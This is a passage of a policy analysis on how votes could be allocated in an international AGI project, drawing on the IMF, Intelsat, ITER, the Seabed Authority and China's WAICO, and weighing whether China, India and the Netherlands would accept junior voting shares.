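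The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) compared nine global funds and drew principles for financing AI from them. One is that no contributor should hold more than 20 percent of the voting rights. The IMF would meet this limit because the United States has 16.49 percent, while ITER and the Forethought plan would not. But the American veto at the IMF shows that a cap on votes does little to limit blocking power if the threshold for decisions is high enough.

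Critics of contribution-weighted voting can also cite recent evidence about the IMF. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) calculates that voting power there costs low-income countries 26 times as much as others. This cost must be relative to their means, because basic votes make each vote cheaper in SDRs for small members. The same study finds that around 70 percent of World Bank and IMF money goes to countries aligned with the G7. This is consistent with large shareholders steering loans to their allies, though aligned countries may also differ from others in how much help they need.

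Other designers choose the leading members by their importance to AI. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would start with only the United States and China on its executive council, because they are the leading AI powers. The treaty would restrict AI development, so members would contribute mainly by agreeing to stop.

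### What would count as a contribution

The IMF measures quotas in a single unit, the SDR. An AI body would need more than money, and Forethought's proposal would let members contribute services or products as well. The proposal sets no rates for converting these contributions into a common unit, although those rates would determine the votes.

| Contribution | Who would gain votes | Can members measure it? |
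|---|---|---|
| Money | Rich countries | Yes |
| Computing power | The United States by a wide margin | Roughly, and the answer depends on what they count |
| Chip-making equipment and factories | The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea | Sales are easy to measure, but importance is not |
| Researchers | The countries they come from or those where they work | Numbers are easy to count, but quality is not |
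| Energy | Countries with plentiful power, including the United States | Yes, but it is a poor guide to computing done |
| Restraint from separate training | Countries that could otherwise train advanced models | Not yet reliably |

**Money** is the easiest contribution to count, but the sums would be far larger than those at the IMF. Suppose the project gave away the reserved 10 percent and raised $1 trillion from investors in the other 90. The United States would owe about $578 billion, roughly five times its IMF quota, and the eight other founders would owe an average of about $21 billion each. An IMF quota is also close to a deposit, whereas equity in an AI project could lose its value.

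Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Companies would get no votes under the Forethought plan, so members would have to decide whether a company's chips count towards its home country's share. If they did, the United States could gain votes from private investment without spending public money. Otherwise, governments would have to buy or rent the chips before they counted.

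**Chip-making equipment** is hard to value because the suppliers depend on one another. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories cannot currently replace, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Losing either company would leave the project with few advanced chips. If members valued each contribution by what they would lose without it, ASML and TSMC could each claim credit for nearly all the chips, for a total of almost 200 percent. Sales figures avoid this double counting but understate how much the others need each supplier.

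Politics can override both measures, as the case of Taiwan shows. Forethought would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could invest later under the name "Chinese Taipei", and might get its equity at a discount in return for access to its factories. The discount would in effect put a price on that access, which the members would have to negotiate.

**Researchers** could be counted by nationality or by place of work, and the choice would matter for countries whose scientists emigrate. Curl suggests using the number of researchers or published papers to set members' fees. At CERN, Italians make up 16.1 percent of personnel and Germans 9.3 percent, so Italy would pay more than Germany despite having a smaller economy. Curl expects members to game such a measure and recommends hiring on merit and capping fees. If each researcher added to a country's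 votes instead of its fees, governments would have a motive to place as many of their own people as possible.

**Energy** is easy to meter, but efficient chips do more computing with the same electricity, so a country with old hardware could earn more votes for the same amount of computing. The United States would do well on this measure too, since its data centres use more energy than those of any other region.

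**Restraint** may be worth more to the project than anything else on the list, because one of the project's aims is to have no close rival. Its value depends on what a country would otherwise have done. Tuvalu gives up nothing by not training a giant model, while China gives up a great deal. Forethought's reserved equity does not reflect this difference, since it would be divided among countries equally or by population. But a rule that rewarded countries for what they gave up would give them a reason to build the ability to race first.

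Members would also have to check that others were keeping their promises. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments cannot yet rely on either meters built into chips or cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained. Restraint therefore works better as a condition of membership, which a country either meets or fails, than as a quantity that earns votes.

### American and Chinese shares by economy and by computing power

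The choice of measure would affect the balance between the United States and China more than most details of the formula.

| Measure | United States (%) | China (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| IMF votes | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| IMF calculated quota share | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| AI computing power since 2022, by destination | 72 | About 10 |
| AI computing power at the end of 2025, by owner | At least 71 | Just over 5 |

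In Bostrom's figures, the United States has 26 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates and about 15 percent at purchasing power parity. China's economy is smaller than the US economy on the first measure and larger on the second. The two countries' calculated quota shares at the IMF are almost equal.

The research group Epoch AI published the figures by destination in *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026. They include the chips that China makes itself, and they put the US share at about seven times China's. The figure for Chinese ownership comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The American ownership figure counts only the five largest owners, and the ratio between the two is about 14 to 1. Neither measure shows who uses the chips, since Epoch AI points out that most leading AI developers do not own the hardware they train on.

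China's true share is also uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing power as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's data are opaque. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought China chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The uncertainty about smuggling alone is therefore nearly 8 percent of the world's capacity, not much less than China's entire estimated share. A government that wanted more votes might have to declare smuggled chips.

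Another drawback of basing votes on computing power is that one member can hold down another's share. American export controls restrict the chips and equipment that China can buy. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. In a body that weighted votes by computing power, those controls would reduce China's share of the votes. The IMF's formula is less open to this because no member has as much control over another's GDP.

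At the IMF, China can cite the quota formula to argue for a larger share. In an AI body that counted computing power, the formula would give China a small share, so China would have reason to argue for GDP, population or restraint as the measure. The United States would have reason to prefer computing power.

### How Intelsat recalculated shares

The original Intelsat shows that members can revise shares without negotiating each time. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the two phases of Intelsat's history.

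Intelsat's interim agreements, signed in 1964, allocated votes by estimated telephone traffic. The United States made the most international calls, and it also benefited because domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres counted, which brought in calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. By Forethought's account, it began with 60.1 percent of the votes. New members could take at most 17 percent in total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since 83 percent of 60.1 is 49.9, and a floor of 50.5 percent implies a starting share of about 60.8 percent.

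Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. For some of them, including budgets and launches, the additional share fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so European governments could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. Forethought's two-thirds rule for AGI is similar, and would require the American votes plus another 14.7 percent if all equity carries votes.

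Definitive agreements replaced this system in 1973 and tied shares to actual use of the satellites. The detailed rules appear in English in the Republic of Cyprus' *Ο περί της Συμφωνίας Λειτουργίας Αναφορικά με το Διεθνή Οργανισμό Τηλεπικοινωνιών* (1998), the law by which Cyprus ratified them. They worked as follows:

1. Intelsat took the charges each member owed for using the satellites over the previous six months and divided them by the number of days they covered.
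2. A member's share of all such use became its investment share, with a minimum of 0.05 percent.
3. Intelsat repeated the calculation every 1 March, and also when a member joined or left.
4. Members whose shares had risen paid those whose shares had fallen, based on the value of Intelsat's assets after depreciation and debts.
5. The new shares counted for voting from the next ordinary meeting of the members' representatives.

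If the net assets were worth $500 million, a member whose share rose from 2 to 3 percent would pay $5 million. Shares could shift without the total growing, whereas the IMF normally shifts them only when it raises quotas. A member that lost votes also received cash for them. IMF members that accept a smaller share get nothing comparable, which is one reason they resist.

The rule still let a member whose use had grown ask for a smaller increase in its share, provided that others were willing to take more. Under the main agreement, as published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, even a member that used no satellite capacity received the minimum share.

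Negotiators had reason to favour regular revision because, if shares stayed fixed while use changed, some members would own much more of the system than they used and others much less. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) argued that periodic adjustment would stop this imbalance from growing and reduce the payments needed to make up for it.

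The United States lost its majority in 1973, when the new agreements capped its votes at 40 percent regardless of use. According to Forethought, it also lost the power to block a decision alone, even with 40 percent of the votes, because the Board of Governors could settle important matters with either two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors.

| Body | Leading member's share of votes | Can it pass ordinary decisions alone? | Can it block major decisions alone? |
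|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | United States, 16.49% | No | Yes |
| ITER | European Union, 45.6% | No | Yes, as can every member |
| Intelsat, 1964 to 1973 | United States, at least 50.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Intelsat from 1973 | United States, at most 40% | No | No |
| Intelsat for AGI | United States, at least 52% | Yes | Yes |

The last row assumes that members measure majorities by votes or by total equity. The United States has at least 52 percent by either measure.

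American negotiators had accepted the prospect of this loss in 1964. They wanted a quick agreement while their technical lead was greatest, and the Europeans wanted a promise of later talks, when they expected to be stronger. The interim agreements obliged the United States to convene those talks, which began in 1969 and produced a text in 1971. Similar promises by IMF members since 2010 have not led to a realignment.

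### Automatic revision in an AI body

Forethought's proposal is closer to Intelsat's first phase than to Intelsat's second. Equity shares are fixed, and members would agree on definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Until then, the United States could block any amendment under the draft treaty. Intelsat's members expected the American lead to shrink before the second round of talks, but Forethought recognises that if the American lead in AI grew, the United States might be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for control now.

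A rule that revised voting shares automatically from the start would depend less on a promise. Use of the project's models would most closely match Intelsat's measure. The project would have billing records, and a member could not inflate its use without paying for it. But satellite capacity was open to all members on similar terms, while an AI project might restrict its strongest models for safety. Whoever decided which countries could use those models would also be deciding future voting shares. Under the Forethought plan, deploying a model is a major decision, but setting prices and terms of access might not be.

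Automatic revision of voting shares could be unstable because computing power changes so fast. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a member that held 40 percent of the total and bought no new chips would hold about 12 percent a year later. Over five years, the longest gap the IMF's charter allows between quota reviews, capacity would grow almost 400-fold. Shares set at the start would then be based on an amount of capacity equal to about a quarter of a percent of the total at the end.

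Averaging over several years, as the IMF does with GDP over three years, would smooth these swings but make the figures out of date. At the same growth rate, capacity three years ago would have been about one thirty-sixth of today's. Members could instead limit how far any share moved in a year. They would face the same dispute as IMF members over what counts as "excessive change", but would need to settle it only once, when they wrote the rule.

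Intelsat could also correct a mistake in voting shares more easily than an AI body could. If a member had too few votes one year, the annual calculation raised its share the next, and the satellites still worked much as before. In an AI body, a country whose share rose could not take back a model that the other members had already released.

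## Would rising powers accept junior weight in an AI body?

The IMF's record suggests an argument that they would. It has four premises:

1. Rising powers stayed in the IMF with junior weight.
2. They stayed because membership was worth more to them than the missing votes, and because they expected their shares to rise.
3. An AI body would offer comparable benefits at comparable stakes.
4. The leading member could credibly promise to revise the shares.

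If one premise fails, the argument fails, though a country might still join for other reasons.

### Staying is weaker evidence than joining

The first premise is historically accurate. China, India and Brazil remained IMF members during the five years it took the US Congress to approve the 2010 quota reforms, and through two later reviews that did not realign quota shares.

Rising powers have hedged against their junior weight in the IMF by founding rival banks. These banks do the IMF little harm, but an AI body might not survive similar hedging, because a member that kept a separate project to build advanced models would revive the race the body was meant to end. An AI body would therefore need fuller acceptance from its rising members than the IMF has ever had.

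India, Brazil and China never had to decide, as major powers, whether to join the IMF with a small share of the votes. India and Brazil joined in the 1940s, when neither was a leading economy and India was still under British rule. The People's Republic took over China's seat in 1980, when the country was poor and the rules were long settled. A member has to weigh its position against what it would lose by leaving, while a country that hasn't joined can hold out for better terms.

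Bodies that rising powers joined knowing they would have junior weight are better evidence. China and India joined ITER, the fusion project, with far fewer votes than the European Union, and India joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) with far fewer than China. Each ITER member can veto the budget and other major decisions, and losing a vote at the AIIB does India little harm. These two cases suggest that rising powers will accept junior weight when they can block the decisions that matter most, or when those decisions can't hurt them much.

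It is harder to say whether rising powers stayed in the IMF because they expected revision. The last realignment was more than ten years ago, and they have had only promises of another since. They may still expect larger shares, or they may be willing to stay without them. If they would stay anyway, a promise of revision matters less than the fourth premise implies, at least once a country has joined.

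### What a lost vote costs

Research on how states choose voting rules is relevant mainly to the third premise. According to Forethought's summary, Posner and Sykes's *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014) describes a trade-off between decision costs and exploitation costs. Requiring a larger majority raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs, because the majority can outvote fewer states.

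An imaginary body with ten equal members shows the trade-off. Suppose each member objects to one proposal in ten, independently of the others:

| Votes needed, out of 10 | Proposals that pass | Proposals that pass over a given member's objection |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6 | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| 8 | 93.0% | 7.7% |
| 9 | 73.6% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 0% |

Unanimity protects every member from being outvoted, but it blocks about two-thirds of proposals even though each member supports nine in ten of them. States that expect to be badly hurt by losing a vote may still prefer unanimity.

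Posner and Sykes expect states to accept lower majority thresholds when they are similar to one another or put a high value on the future. A patient state can tolerate losing one vote because it expects to win others. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* starts from the problem that nobody can force a sovereign country to obey a vote it has lost. In its model, unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions, but majority rule does better when members tend to agree.

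A simple version of the reasoning shows why AI is a hard case. Suppose a country gains b from each year of cooperation, and values each year's gain at a fraction d of the gain a year earlier. If ignoring a vote would end the cooperation, the country does better to obey as long as:

Cost of obeying < b × d / (1 − d)

With d at 0.9, the country would accept a decision that caused it a loss of nine times its yearly gain. Few IMF decisions cause a large member a loss that large. A decision to deploy a very powerful AI system might, and it might also leave the losing side with no later votes worth winning. The right-hand side would then shrink towards zero, even for a patient country.

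In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) compiled the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations. According to Forethought, they found that unanimity was more common in small organisations and in those concerned with security, while the level of democracy among the founders made no significant difference. NATO, a security organisation, decides by unanimity.

This is a correlation, and military alliances differ from development banks in many ways besides their subject. The Council of the European Union gives a cleaner comparison because its members are the same whatever the subject. They pass most laws by qualified majority but still require unanimity on security and tax.

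The United Nations Security Council, the main international body for security, is a counterexample, because nearly every country has accepted junior weight in it, or usually no vote at all. Its resolutions on security bind every UN member, yet only 15 states vote on them and only five have a permanent seat with a veto. *Optimal voting rules for international organizations* uses a formal model to derive a council with permanent, veto-holding members as the best arrangement under certain conditions.

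China and the United States are both permanent members of the UN Security Council, so although the Council is good evidence that smaller states will accept unequal votes on security, it is no evidence that a great power will. If China accepted a small voting share in an AI body, it would be giving up the equality with the United States that it has on the Council, and doing so in a field it regards as strategic.

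States have also accepted majority votes on security matters when the body has little power of its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has a 35-member board with 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. The board normally decides by majority, and it can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish one. In the UN General Assembly, where small countries can outvote large ones, the powerful states made sure from the beginning that resolutions would not bind them.

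### What exclusion would cost

Defenders of the third premise can answer that staying out of an AI body might be far more dangerous than losing votes inside it. Forethought warns that if a few countries developed AGI without the rest, the rest would risk "total disempowerment". A country outside the project would have no vote, and the same AI system could still threaten it.

A country's decision can be reduced to one comparison. Let B be the benefits of membership, such as access to models and a share of the profits. Let L be the loss if others used advanced AI recklessly or against the country's interests, and let q be the chance of that loss. Joining is worthwhile if:

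B > (q inside − q outside) × L

The size of the possible loss does not settle the matter, because the loss counts only so far as joining changes its likelihood. In the following illustration, with invented numbers, L is 100 and B is 10:

| Country | Chance of the loss outside | Chance of the loss inside | Net gain from joining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Has no advanced AI programme | 20% | 15% | +15 |
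| Must close an advanced programme to join | 10% | 25% | −5 |
| Must close its programme but can veto dangerous decisions | 10% | 12% | +8 |

The first country loses nothing by joining and gains a little influence. The second gives up its main protection, which is the ability to match or deter the leader with its own models. A small share of the votes does not replace that protection, but a veto could if the leader obeyed it.

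China has never had to give up its fallback to take part in the IMF. If the Fund treated it badly, it could rely on its own large official reserves. The nearest equivalent in AI would be China's own advanced models. Under Forethought's plan, members would have to stop training such models outside the project, which would be like asking China to hand over its reserves in exchange for an IMF quota.

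The leading states could also deliberately make staying out more damaging, as they did when they created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. Some members of the GATT, the older trade agreement, disliked the new commitments. The major trading powers withdrew from the GATT and signed the new treaty among themselves, so any other member that wanted to keep its trade benefits with them had to sign too. Forethought quotes the judgement that the complainants "had little choice but to capitulate".

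The same method might work in AI on countries that depend on American models or chips, but it works less well on a country with its own suppliers. Reluctant members also have more reason to cheat. The GATT holdouts could hardly hide their tariffs, but members of an AI body cannot yet reliably check whether others are training models in secret.

A rising power's answer would depend heavily on how it expects the AI race to go. A government that believes it can catch up has reason to refuse junior weight. One that believes it is falling hopelessly behind may find a small share attractive, but by then the leader has less reason to offer it. The best time for an agreement is probably while both sides are unsure how the race will go. The governments that negotiated Intelsat's interim agreements in 1964 were in roughly that position.

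### A promise that Congress could stop

There is some historical precedent for the fourth premise. The United States accepted a smaller share of Intelsat's votes in 1973 and of the IMF's in 2010. But it was the executive branch that agreed to the IMF reduction, Congress took five years to approve it, and later promises have not led to new shares.

An AI treaty could run into the same trouble, with a higher threshold for approval. The IMF reform needed an ordinary act of Congress, while a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 could block one. If shares were written into the treaty, each revision might need another such vote. An administration could instead seek an ordinary act, which both houses would have to pass.

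Delay would also do more damage in an AI body. The IMF's work changed slowly during the five-year wait, but AI is moving so fast that a country might receive its promised votes after the project had made the decisions that country cared about.

Few American voters cared about the IMF, so legislators could ignore it or trade it for something else. An AI treaty would be much harder to ignore. That attention might speed up ratification, but it could just as easily make it harder for a senator to vote to give China or India more influence. The IMF record does not show which effect would be stronger.

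The leader's incentives also change after signing. Before an agreement, the United States might need other countries' money, researchers and chip-making machines, but it would need them less once the project had trained its models. A rising power would be right to discount a promise that the United States will hand over votes at that point, when its partners would have the least to offer in return.

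### The leader that stayed out of the Seabed Authority

A body can avoid junior weight by giving members equal votes, but the leading state may then stay out. The International Seabed Authority licenses mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters. States created it under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, before such mining was practical, to prevent conflict over the minerals and share the royalties. It is one of the few attempts to settle the control of a technology in advance. The United States is not a member, though almost all other large economies are.

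Each state has one vote. To protect the countries with most at stake, a 1994 agreement divided the seats on the Authority's 36-member Council into four chambers:

| Chamber | Seats |
|---|---:|
| Largest consumers of the minerals | 4 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 |
| Exporters of the same minerals | 4 |
| Developing states, including some with special interests | 24 |

A substantive decision needs two-thirds of the whole Council, and a majority in any chamber can block it. Three of the four investors can therefore block a decision, though they hold only a twelfth of the Council's seats. Decisions on distributing the benefits need unanimity.

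The Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement, so the executive branch was willing to accept the chambers, but the Senate has never given its consent. Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out because it did not get the weighted votes it wanted, but that is probably too simple. The case supports the ratification problem at least as well as it supports the idea that leaders insist on weighted votes.

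The Authority could carry on without the United States because the minerals lie outside any country's territory and mining was slow to develop. An AI body would have a harder time because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Without the United States, it would have little direct control over the most advanced systems. Designers who offer equal votes to attract China and India could lose the member whose restraint matters most.

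### China's organisation and its voting rule

China has already sponsored an AI body with equal votes. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it that November at an Asia-Pacific leaders' summit, according to Fudan University. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

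By November the organisation had 38 founding members. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification on 6 November, and Xinhua reported three days later that China was the first country to ratify. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, WAICO's Council must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, it decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. This is a common arrangement. Lockwood Payton (2010) notes that many organisations with formal voting rules take decisions by consensus. A meeting is valid if two-thirds of members attend, which gives these minimum numbers:

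| Members | Needed for a valid meeting | Votes to pass a decision at the smallest valid meeting | Votes to pass with everyone present |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

These figures assume that nobody abstains. Magliveras gives slightly lower figures and worries that, with three members, one vote could carry a decision. But two-thirds of two rounds up to two, so both voters would have to agree.

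WAICO will set members' dues by a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and can adjust them for a country's level of development. Members that pay more get no extra votes. China supports contribution-weighted voting at the IMF, so its view of such voting evidently depends on the institution.

If all 38 founders ratify, China will hold 2.6 percent of the votes in WAICO, less than half its share in the IMF. China can accept such a small share because it designed the organisation and hosts the headquarters, and most other members have limited AI capabilities. WAICO's main tasks are training, matching suppliers of technology with users, and coordinating standards, so a lost vote would not stop a Chinese company from training a model. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* leaves open whether members will shape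 the rules together or adopt Chinese-led standards.

Chinese officials present the organisation as an answer to under-representation. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi describes it as a response to the call of the Global South. A November commentary in Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, complained that developing countries are seriously under-represented in AI governance. After making this case in public, China would find it awkward to accept a small weighted share elsewhere, though its IMF membership shows that it could still do so.

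### Equal votes at the UN and no joint governance from Washington

China also favours the United Nations. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework. It would not be a junior member there, because it has one vote in the General Assembly, as the United States does, and both have a veto in the Security Council.

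In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for two bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. The Assembly normally decides by majority vote, with one vote per country. Magliveras points out that these efforts cannot produce binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty. Equal votes are easy to offer when decisions aren't binding, because no state can lose much by being outvoted.

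American policy is to refuse joint governance of AI. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). At the Security Council that week, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting international dialogue drift into global governance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

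Washington prefers partnerships among selected countries. At a summit in June, State Department official Jacob Helberg urged governments to cooperate with other free-market economies and treat AI as an opportunity, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Such partnerships can secure chips and investment without giving anyone a vote over what American companies build.

For now, there is no promise to assess under the fourth premise, because the leading state is not offering a body with shares to revise. This could change. Forethought wrote its plan for the possibility that some event suddenly shifts political opinion, and by September several leaders of the American AI industry had called for a coordinated slowdown. Even then, a rising power would have reason to ask how long a new American position would last.

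### China, India and the Netherlands

China would probably refuse the terms Forethought proposes. China could join only as a non-founding member, because Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. It would have to stop training its own advanced models, and it would not get enough votes to block a major decision alone. The IMF offers no precedent for China accepting such terms.

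China might accept a small voting share if it also had a veto over the decisions that threatened it, much as it did in ITER, although it would then have junior weight only on the less important questions. It might also accept one if it fell so far behind in AI that its own programme offered little protection. Export controls make that more likely, but they could equally persuade Chinese leaders that the United States would use any joint body to keep China behind.

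India is a more likely member, but its record is mixed. It has accepted small shares in the IMF and the Chinese-led AIIB without needing to be the leading power in either. Because it is further from the AI frontier, it would also give up less by closing a programme. In the comparison above, it looks more like the first country than the second.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a rising power may refuse junior status. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires all other members to renounce them. India never joined, objecting that the treaty discriminated between countries, and later built its own weapons. If an AI body offered India cheap access to models and a modest vote, the IMF might be a good guide to its response. A permanent ban on training advanced models that exempted only the founders' project would be much more like the nuclear treaty.

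India has also not joined WAICO, according to SESEC's list of members, although Brazil, Russia, South Africa and Indonesia have. Equal votes were evidently not enough to bring India in. Its rivalry with China may be part of the reason, but its absence does not show that it would prefer an American-led body.

The Netherlands has the least to fear from junior weight. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, gives it leverage, but it has no national programme that could compete with the largest American and Chinese ones. It has accepted junior weight at the AIIB, and in 2012 it joined the European Stability Mechanism, a euro-area rescue fund that weights votes by contribution. It is also used to relying on the United States for its defence through NATO, where each member can block a decision.

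The Netherlands would give up the freedom to decide who can buy its machines. Forethought suggests that countries in its position could threaten to withhold equipment or sell it to China. It concedes that such threats sound far-fetched today but argues that they would become more believable close to AGI. They would be most powerful before the project had its chips. A Dutch government that wanted votes should therefore ask for them early, preferably together with Japan, South Korea and Germany, since a buyer could try to play suppliers off against each other.

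The Dutch may still get no offer. If the United States can secure machines and chips through ordinary partnerships, it has little reason to offer votes in exchange for them. Even middle powers willing to accept junior weight could go without an offer.

### Authorising changes in advance

The most direct remedy for the ratification problem is for legislatures to approve future changes when they approve the treaty. Congress could authorise a range for the American share and a formula for moving within it, as Intelsat's members did when they agreed to recalculate shares every year. A rising power could then gain votes without further action by Congress.

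Suppose the United States began with 52 percent and agreed that the formula could lower its share by at most two points a year, to a floor of 40 percent. At the maximum rate, the full change would take six years, but the American majority would disappear after the first. Legislators would notice this, and advance approval would require them to accept the whole concession at once. That may make the first vote harder, but it removes the later ones.

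It also binds the United States less firmly than it seems to. A later Congress could repeal the authority or refuse to fund the project, and a president might withdraw. But someone would have to commit these breaches openly, whereas Congress delayed the 2010 IMF reform by doing nothing. A rising power should also check whether the formula could work against it, since one based on computing power could raise the leader's share.

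### Expiry dates

At the IMF, members who gain from old shares can keep them simply by waiting. An expiry date would prevent this by ending the shares unless members renewed them.

What happens on that day matters more than the date. Suppose the leader has 52 percent of the votes and the treaty cuts its share to 40 percent unless members reach a new agreement. The leader should then prefer any settlement that gives it more than 40 percent. If the leader would instead keep its 52 percent, its partners should prefer any settlement that gives it less. If the whole organisation would dissolve, the leader may be happy to let it expire, because most of the data centres and staff are likely to be on its territory.

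The date also has to come early enough for members to undo what the project has done. Forethought's plan would let definitive arrangements wait up to five years after AGI, which might be too late. A series of short terms would suit rising powers better, but members would have to bargain often while the project was trying to work quickly.

### Double majorities

O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe a recurring dispute in which rich states claim more power because they pay more and poor states appeal to sovereign equality. A double majority, which requires a majority of countries as well as of weighted votes, partly meets both claims.

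The Council of the European Union uses such a rule. Most laws need the support of 55 percent of its members, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal on population grounds takes at least four members, so the three largest cannot do it alone. The chambers of the Seabed Authority similarly prevent investors and developing states from ignoring each other.

This helps small and middle powers more than it helps China, which counts as one country however large it is and so would need allies to block a decision. In a body of all 193 UN members that required two-thirds of them to agree, blocking would take 65 countries. If all 38 of WAICO's founders voted with China, they would still be 27 short. China might have no allies in a small body of rich democracies.

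The United States would also keep its own veto, as it does at the IMF. A double majority can stop it from acting with only a few close partners, but other members could not impose a change it opposes.

### Equal votes on safety

Members could instead keep weighted votes for budgets and contracts but give each country an equal say in decisions that might endanger it, such as whether to deploy a model. This fits the evidence on voting rules better than the other remedies do. States already treat money and security differently within the same organisation, and the leader would still control most of what it paid for.

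One equal vote would not reassure China, however, because the other nine members could outvote it as easily as they could outvote New Zealand. China would want a veto over deployments. If all ten members had a veto and objected as often as in the earlier illustration, about two-thirds of deployments would be blocked. Some members might also use their vetoes to slow the project while they trained models in secret.

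A time limit like the one in Intelsat's interim rules would reduce both problems. An AI body could let any member halt a deployment for 60 days and require three members to extend the halt. The body would have to stop members from halting the same model one after another, because ten of them could delay it for 600 days.

Members would also argue about which decisions concern safety. The size of a training run looks like a budget question, but it becomes a safety question if the larger model turns out to be dangerous. Intelsat had a milder version of this dispute over whether a matter was procedural or substantive. The chairman decided, and the Board needed a two-thirds majority to overrule him. In an AI body where the United States held 52 percent of the votes, that rule would let an American chairman classify decisions as he liked. Members would need to classify decisions by equal votes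 too, or list the safety decisions in the treaty and accept that the list would soon be out of date.
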